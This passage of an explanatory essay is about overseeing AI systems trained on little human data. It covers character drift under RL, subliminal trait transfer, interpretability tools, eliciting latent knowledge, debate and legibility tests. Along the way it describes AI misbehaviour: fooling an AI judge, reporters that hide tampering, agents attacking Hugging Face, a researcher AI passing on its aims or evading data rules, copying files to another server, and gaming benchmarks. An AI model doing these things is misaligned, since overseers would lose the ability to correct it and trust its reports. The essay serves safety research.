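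Byrnes thinks the decency of current models comes from imitating people and would disappear if imitation stopped being the main source of their behaviour. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find whole new sciences inside. To stop errors from building up, something in the box would have to judge new ideas by their results and decide which to keep. As the models learned from those judgements, the influence of human text would fade, leaving systems that cared only about whatever the judgements rewarded.

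Developers could keep training the model to have good character along the way, but Byrnes doubts this would work because such training relies on associations learned from people. If everyone who had ever written "I'll be honest" had then lied, training a model to say that it was honest would teach it to lie. A model that had drifted far from human text might also lose the normal association between claiming to be honest and being honest. Developers could instead have a fixed AI judge score the model's character, but strong training on those scores might teach the model to fool the judge, and weak training might not stop the drift.

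A more optimistic participant in the same discussion thought a good character was more likely than not to survive continued training. People also set themselves difficult goals and learn from results, and they often notice when succeeding would conflict with what they care about. Byrnes doesn't believe language models could do this kind of open-ended research, so the argument in his box is about what would happen if they could. That argument applies more directly to a superhuman AI researcher, which would make discoveries that no human text contains.

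Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. A good enough imitator does roughly what the people it imitates would do, and almost nobody tries to wipe out humanity. This argument is less reassuring about a model that RL has pushed well beyond imitating people. It also doesn't apply to a successor that imitates another AI's output, because an imitator's safety depends on the safety of what it imitates.

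Pachocki sees weaknesses in both of the main ways developers now align models. In one, an AI judge rewards the model during RL for behaviour that fits a written set of principles. This works well on average but can fail in situations that training didn't cover. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, they followed a rule against manipulating people but broke the spirit of other things they had been taught.

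The other way is to draw on pretraining, by adding documents that show good behaviour or by selecting a good character. Pachocki says this lacks "robustness to further optimization pressure", because a model that starts with decent-sounding thoughts can, with enough training on very hard goals, learn to distort them to justify whatever achieves the goal. He gives no measurements, but the effects of the good documents mostly faded in OpenAI's follow-up experiment, which is consistent with his claim. A model trained without human data would lack even this fragile starting point, and its developers would have to rely much more on rewards.

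### Designing the data for good character

Losing human text could also be an opportunity. Millidge argues that synthetic data gives designers control over everything a model learns, whereas human text contains whatever people happened to write. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, an online forum post, develops this into a detailed proposal. Its title refers to an essay in which Sutton argues that simple methods using a lot of data and computing power usually beat carefully engineered ones.

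The proposal starts from the view that people are poor models for a very powerful AI. Human societies keep selfishness in check with laws and police, and dictators who escaped those checks have often acted selfishly. An AI that learned to act like a person might understand human values perfectly and still put itself first once nobody could stop it.

The simplest remedy would be to train a model only on synthetic text in which every character cares about the well-being of all humanity. Real people aren't like that, so the training data would contain nothing about them. When the model encountered them, it might misunderstand them, reject them as impostors or try to change their nature.

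The proposal therefore includes realistic human behaviour but labels it. Special markers separate text about people from text by an AI that always acts for the good of humanity. The AI text also explains what was wrong with bad human behaviour. After training, the software starts every response in the AI's voice and stops the response if the model starts to leave that voice. The model can then describe a burglar and predict what he'll do, but it shouldn't act like one. As support, the proposal cites an earlier experiment in which labelling bad behaviour in the pretraining data worked better than removing it.

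The proposal assumes that a model with human-level ability would need up to a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens of text, or roughly ten billion books. Paying human authors to write that much would cost about $100 trillion. An AI could write and check it for about $40 billion. This estimate assumes ten passes through the text, with a quarter of the work being writing and the rest reading, at the prices OpenAI then charged for GPT-4o.

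The AI writing this dataset would have to know what good behaviour looks like in billions of situations, including ones that people disagree about. If it makes the same subtle mistake throughout, the new model will learn that mistake. Designing this AI therefore means solving most of the original alignment problem. Under the proposal, the AI wouldn't be fully aligned, so catching its errors would depend on careful instructions and repeated checks.

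It also suggests having several of the resulting models check one another. If each acts on human motives 1% of the time, the chance that at least two out of three do so at once is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. That holds only if the models fail independently, as the proposal acknowledges, and models trained on the same flawed dataset probably wouldn't.

Whoever designs the data also controls it, so if people leave the design to a superhuman AI researcher, they have to trust the AI's idea of good behaviour or find a way to check it. Developers already use the milder version, in which documents about good AI behaviour supplement human text. *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a later post by the same writer, welcomes Anthropic's use of it.

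### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking the data by reading it may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. The experiment goes as follows:

1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
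2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune another model, the student, on the remaining answers without telling it about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student started out as the same model. Mathematics helps to explain why. Suppose that a small change Δ to the weights gave the teacher its trait, and that the student starts from the weights the teacher had before this change. If the student takes one small training step to match the teacher's outputs, on any data at all, its own change s satisfies approximately

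s · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0,

where η is the step size and J describes how the outputs on that data respond to each weight. The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and it usually moves the student towards it. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so this guarantee no longer holds.

In an invented example, two weights affect the numbers a model writes, and the second also controls its preference for cats. Raising the first weight by 1 shifts the numbers by 1, and raising the second by 1 shifts them by 0.5. The teacher's second weight has increased by 1, so its numbers have shifted by 0.5. To match that shift, ordinary training raises the student's first weight by 0.4 and its second by 0.2. The student therefore acquires a fifth of the teacher's increased preference for cats, even though its training data never mentions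 them.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues studied it in open models from Alibaba and Google in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA saves computing resources during fine-tuning by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Its "rank" sets the number of added weights. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all.

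The invented example suggests a possible reason. If a hundred weights, rather than one, affected only the numbers, the student could match the teacher mostly by adjusting those weights, and it would acquire only about 0.25% of the change in the cat weight.

The effect also depended on the instructions that came before each question. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the student mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the test kept the standard instructions from fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues left them out. They also cite earlier work that removed the effect by ignoring the numbers on which the teacher and student would have made different predictions.

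A successor pretrained from random weights, with every weight trainable, therefore seems unlikely to pick up traits through subliminal learning. The risk is greater for a successor that starts as a copy of the current model, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, and then learns from that model's output. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models that they fine-tuned through the company's service, and OpenAI hasn't published how that service works. Although Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning an unreliable channel, an AI researcher that wanted to pass on its own aims could test different settings until it found one that worked.

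### Knowing about people and acting like them

Human data can teach a model about people without teaching it to behave like them. An experienced swindler, for example, may understand lonely pensioners better than their families do. A superhuman AI researcher might keep some human text because its successors need the contingent information in it. Whether they would also learn decency from it depends on how the training used it.

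Suppose a developer has thousands of recorded conversations between honest insurance agents and their customers. A model trained to imitate the agents chooses each reply about as often as they would:

π(reply | conversation) ≈ h(reply | conversation),

where h describes how the agents behave. Another model uses the same recordings only to predict how customers react, and then chooses the reply with the best expected result:

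reply = argmax Σ P(reaction | conversation, reply) · V(reaction),

where V is the value its training places on each reaction. If the honest agents frighten a customer into buying 2% of the time, the imitator will do so about 2% of the time. If frightening customers raises the chance of a sale from 20% to 35%, and V counts only sales, the other model will do it every time. Both models learned from the same honest people.

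Ordinary pretraining teaches a model about people and gives it their writing habits at the same time, because the model initially writes using the same probabilities it learned for predicting human text. RL then changes those habits and may leave the knowledge in place. If a developer trained a model on program output and RL tasks, and added human text only so that it could predict people, the model might never acquire human writing habits. The "Bitter Lesson" proposal deliberately separates knowledge from behavior, so that the model learns about people from realistic human text and learns how to behave from examples of the ideal AI. The resulting AI could behave better than people do if those examples are good enough and the behavior survives later training.

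The difference between knowing what is right and doing it also affects how developers should test a successor. A model can correctly say what an honest insurance agent would tell a widow who doesn't need a policy, and then sell her one anyway. Questions about right and wrong mostly measure what the model knows. To find out how it behaves, testers have to put it in situations where behaving badly would earn it a better score.

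## How people could oversee a model whose concepts they lack

Testers can put a model in situations where it would gain from behaving badly, but this works only if they can recognise the bad behaviour. If the model is much more capable than they are, they may not be able to judge this from its actions alone, and would also want to examine its internals. Most tools for doing that rely at some point on human words or judgements, which a model trained without human data may not share.

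### What interpretability tools need from people

Linear probes, like the ones McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, can find only concepts that people have already defined and labelled.

A sparse autoencoder finds patterns without labels. It is an extra network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity x as a sum of patterns from a long list,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m,

where each d is a pattern and each f is its strength. Training reduces the error in this sum and penalises the total size of the f's, so nearly all of them are zero for any given input. Nothing in the procedure refers to people, and researchers could run it on a model trained only on program output.

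Researchers would get a numbered list of patterns. To learn what pattern 4,117 stands for, a person or a language model has to read the inputs on which it is strongest and propose a description. A description can fit those inputs and still be wrong. For example, the twenty strongest inputs might all be prime numbers, while only 1,000 of the 5,000 inputs on which the pattern is active are primes. Researchers can catch this mistake by testing whether the description predicts the pattern's activity on new inputs. If no description in familiar words predicts it, they have probably found an unfamiliar concept, but they still don't know what it is.

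In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude models with a tool that gives its results directly in words. Their "Jacobian lens" starts from the average effect that activity in one layer has on the last layer:

J = E[∂h_final/∂h_layer].

Here h_layer is a layer's activity at some token, and h_final is the last layer's activity at that token or a later one. The average covers a thousand varied prompts. If we multiply a layer's activity by J and then convert the result into token scores as the model does with its last layer, we get a ranked list of the words that this activity tends to make the model write, now or later.

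For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. As they moved up through the layers, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model they had trained to write malicious code.

The words cover only part of what the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues split the activity for each concept into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part, which is tied to words, made up a median of 6 to 7% of the variation. Yet swapping that part of one concept for the same part of another, such as rugby for soccer, put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%. What a model can report therefore seems to depend on a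 small share of its activity.

A concept without a one-token name may not show up clearly. Even "prompt injection", a hidden instruction in something the model reads, appears as two separate words. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass this part of the activity. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring this part is enough to catch a misaligned model.

The lens also needs a model that uses words. Cowsik and colleagues' learner outputs bytes, so the same calculation would produce 256 directions labeled 0 to 255. If developers later taught such a model English, the lens could read only the activity that affected its English.

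Intervening on a model's internal patterns requires the least understanding from people. If a model stops copying its files to another server whenever researchers suppress pattern 4,117, they have learned that the pattern affects this behaviour, even if they can't say what it represents. They still had to know in advance that copying files was a behaviour to watch for.

### Answers that match what people would believe

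People could train a model to answer questions about what it knows, instead of decoding its concepts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this could go wrong even if all the training answers were correct.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the one whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences protect the diamond. Others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their forecasts look just as good. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, since it correctly forecasts the resulting picture.

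Developers could add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. This training could produce either a direct translator, which finds the answer in the predictor's internal activity and puts it into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. The first three cases in the table are in the training data, and the last comes up only later.

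| Case | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | Diamond gone | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind a crooked photograph | Diamond gone | No | No |
| The AI swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | Diamond gone | No | Yes |

Both reporters get every training answer right, so they have the same training loss and the data gives no reason to prefer either. Mistakes in the labels would make training favour the human simulator. For example, if people were fooled in five of 1,000 training cases, the simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the honest translator only 995.

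Harder training cases help up to a point. A person who plans a theft knows what happened even when an observer doesn't, so their labels would expose a reporter that just copies the observer. But the reporter could then learn to simulate someone who checks for every trick people can think of. It would fail only when the AI used a trick unknown to people, which is when they would most need an honest answer.

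Developers could also favour the simpler reporter. A human simulator has to include a model of how people reason, while a translator may only have to look up a few facts. That advantage depends on how close the predictor's concepts are to ours. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space rather than one for where the diamond is, so the translator has to search through them to find it. If the predictor represented the vault as molecules, atoms or fields, the translator would get longer and longer while the human simulator stayed the same size.

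Decoupled training could help or hurt. It would probably make the model's concepts more foreign and the translator longer. But it would also make a human simulator harder to learn, because a model that had never seen human text would have to learn to predict what people would say from the training answers. A model trained on human text is already good at this. Only experiments could show which effect is larger.

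Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, but ordinary training may turn out better than the worst case. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes could often still read the right answer from the middle layers. On questions harder than those used to fit it, the best kind of probe closed about 75% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings. This is encouraging for models pretrained on human text and for facts that people can state, but it is little evidence about a model whose concepts don't match the questions.

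### Teaching people the model's concepts

People could also learn the concepts they lack, as the grandmasters did to some extent with AlphaZero's. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue that the model should teach them. It would track what a person understands, adjust its explanations and be judged by how much the person learns. They acknowledge that this suits a cooperative model better than one that may be deceptive, because the model decides what to explain.

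A related method is to teach a model new words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it, until prompts containing the word produced text with the desired property. In later experiments, they and a colleague made words for properties such as flattery and short answers, then asked the model what the words meant. To check an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and tested whether it had the same effect. Some explanations contained words that, to a human reader, looked unrelated to the property but still changed the model's behaviour in the same way.

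These experiments mostly gave new names to properties that people already recognised. They also needed a model that could read the rest of the prompt, so a model that knew no human language would have to learn one first.

The number of concepts could be a bigger problem than their difficulty. If a model had 100,000 unfamiliar concepts and a person could learn ten a week, learning them all would take about 190 years. Two hundred specialists could divide them up and finish in about a year, but no single specialist would understand a plan that combined concepts from several specialities. An AI researcher might also have replaced the model with a new one before the year was over.

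### Debate and weaker supervisors

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. Suppose one debater says a million-step proof contains an error. The other must say which half is sound, then which half of the disputed part, and so on. After twenty rounds, the judge has to check only one step.

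Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but mixed results when the judge could see the same material as the debaters.

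These debates ended in points the judge could understand, such as whether a character in a story had lied. A dispute about an unfamiliar concept might end with one debater claiming that pattern 4,117 means the patient is safe and the other denying it. The judge can make progress only if the debaters can explain the pattern in terms of things a person can check.

Christiano and colleagues raise a further difficulty that would remain even if debate worked perfectly. Training a model to predict something may take much less computing power than training AI systems to discover and explain the same thing in human terms. A network might predict how a protein folds long before developers had enough computing power to train a system that could explain why. With a fixed amount of computing power, people could therefore lack explanations for some of what the model can predict.

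Another approach is to train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect answers and hope that it learns the task without copying the mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

(strong model with weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor).

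If the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% when trained on correct labels, the gap between them is 30 points. A strong model that scores 81% when trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered 70% of that gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor could perform at about the level of GPT-3.5. It recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

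This probably worked because the strong model had already learned what the tasks were during pretraining, so rough labels were enough to pick out the right one. Burns and colleagues list this as one reason their test may be too easy, since human text contains many examples of people doing such tasks. A model trained without that text might have no concept for the labels to pick out. It could also learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, as the human simulator does.

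### Who checks an AI interpreter

If there are too many patterns for people to read, another AI system could read them. An interpreter pretrained on human text would at least share our words. Gurnee and colleagues compare their method with others, the most expressive of which describe a model's activity in free text. These descriptions can express relationships that a list of words can't, but they take more computing power to produce and may include things that aren't in the activity.

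In one such method, a model describes the activity in words, and a decoder tests the description by trying to rebuild the activity from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which penalises descriptions that leave out a lot. But as in Hanabi, any consistent code works equally well for the two partners, so "the harbour at night" might come to mean something no reader would guess.

People can also test an interpreter on models with planted secrets, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the model trained to write malicious code. An interpreter that finds nineteen of twenty planted secrets may still do much worse on a decoupled model, because people chose the planted secrets and have words for all of them.

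Developers might have each generation of models interpret the next, so that no interpreter has to explain a model far more advanced than itself, but errors could build up along the chain. If each step preserved 95% of the meaning and the losses were independent, about 60% would remain after ten steps. Developers could detect some of the loss by checking the interpreters' descriptions against a model's later actions, and by comparing descriptions from several interpreters with different training. Agreement between interpreters would be weaker evidence of accuracy if they had all learned from the same model's output.

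### Checking a result without understanding it

Sometimes people can check what a model produces without understanding its concepts. Formal proof is the best case. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem as stated follows from the assumptions, unless the checker has a fault. This holds even if no person has heard of the ideas used in the proof.

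On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

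The rest depended on human readers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two of the manuscripts took from it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A proof checker rejects a step that fails because of a wrong sign, however long the proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the ones without Lean proofs.

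Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so subtraction returns 0 when the result would be negative, and 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem about subtraction can therefore be formally true but mean something different from the corresponding sentence in the paper.

A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found a different kind of mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Even so, anyone who thought Lean had checked the written proof was mistaken.

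A separate human check matters more when one model does all the work. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an announcement saying that, for ten earlier results, OpenAI's model found the arguments, helped people write them up and then translated them into Lean. Lean can check the proof steps, but a person still has to read the formal statement and its definitions. That is usually much less work than checking the proof, as long as the definitions use familiar mathematics. A decoupled model might state its theorems using concepts it invented, which could make even the statements hard to judge.

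A checked proof also doesn't explain anything by itself. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. OpenAI later claimed a result in the mathematics of particle physics with a 1,147-page proof, which it withheld while five physicists decided what to do with it.

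Some of this may just be bad writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop". Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he read were better at citing other people's work. The model had also presumably learned from human mathematics, so the manuscripts are weak evidence about concepts formed without it. But they show that results can arrive faster than people can understand them. In *Import AI 480*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark makes the same point about another AI system's proof of a conjecture in quantum computing, which Lean also accepted.

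An independent advisory group of mathematicians says that machine-made arguments don't remove the need for human understanding, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). At a National Academies workshop in 2023, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg suggested that mathematics could be a good place to test interpretability, because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as insight. For instance, researchers could measure how often experts who study a machine's proof can then use its idea to solve a new problem.

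Outside mathematics, checks are weaker. A clinical trial can show that a drug works when nobody knows why, but a trial of 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of missing a side effect that affects one in 10,000. A proof can cover only what someone has stated formally, such as a rule that a program must never open a network connection. People have no formal rule for whether a plan treats people decently.

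### Rules for the training itself

Developers could avoid some of these problems by controlling how they train a successor, most directly by requiring a stage of training on human language. As far as is publicly known, every developer of frontier language models already includes one. The small experiments that trained models on program output first and natural data second didn't test whether people could understand the resulting models.

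A language stage can let developers influence a model as well as read it. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state relevant ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. In one test without interruptions, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed activity tied to words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose to 0.22, so most of the improvement seems to have depended on that activity.

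The order of the stages might matter a great deal. A model that learned human language early might build its later concepts on it, while one that learned it at the end might use it only for talking to people. No one has tested this at scale. Keeping the language stage would probably do little to lower performance, but limiting later RL so that the model kept using what it had learned would lower it more. DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language lowered performance slightly, but that model had started from human text, so the loss could be much larger for a decoupled model.

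A second safeguard is to record where each piece of training data came from, including which model or program generated it and what checked it. If a successor model had a fault, developers could look for the data that caused it and retrain without that data. Keeping these records would take storage and careful engineering but should hardly affect capability. Developers keep some of these records privately, and the analysis of linked models described earlier gives a theoretical reason to want them. The records wouldn't reveal a trait hidden in innocent-looking data, but they would show which model wrote the data.

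With such records, a regulator or a company could require a minimum share of human data. An AI researcher could meet that requirement without achieving its purpose, for example by putting all the human text at the start and overwriting its effects with later training, or by choosing telephone directories and weather reports. A rule about the finished model would be harder to get around.

Developers could therefore test legibility at every generation. They might show people a model's reasoning and the output of the interpretability tools, ask them to predict what the model will do next, and stop if their accuracy fell too far. They would have to compare each generation with the same early model rather than the previous one. With 400 questions and an accuracy of around 80%, chance alone shifts the difference between two scores by nearly three percentage points. That would hide a loss of two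 points per generation, which would add up to twenty points after ten generations. Developers would also have to keep the questions out of the AI researcher's reach, because some of Chen and colleagues' agents built training data to copy a benchmark's format.

How much performance a company lost by applying the test would depend on how often a successor failed and how much better it was than the one that passed. A company might accept legible models that were 1% worse, but if they were 30% worse, a competitor without the rule would have a large advantage, and an AI researcher told to maximise performance would have a strong reason to argue for an exception. Parts of such a test already exist. OpenAI has measured monitorability from one model to the next, but it released Astra after finding it harder to monitor than its predecessor. No developer is known to have a rule that would block a new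 generation because people could no longer follow its reasoning.
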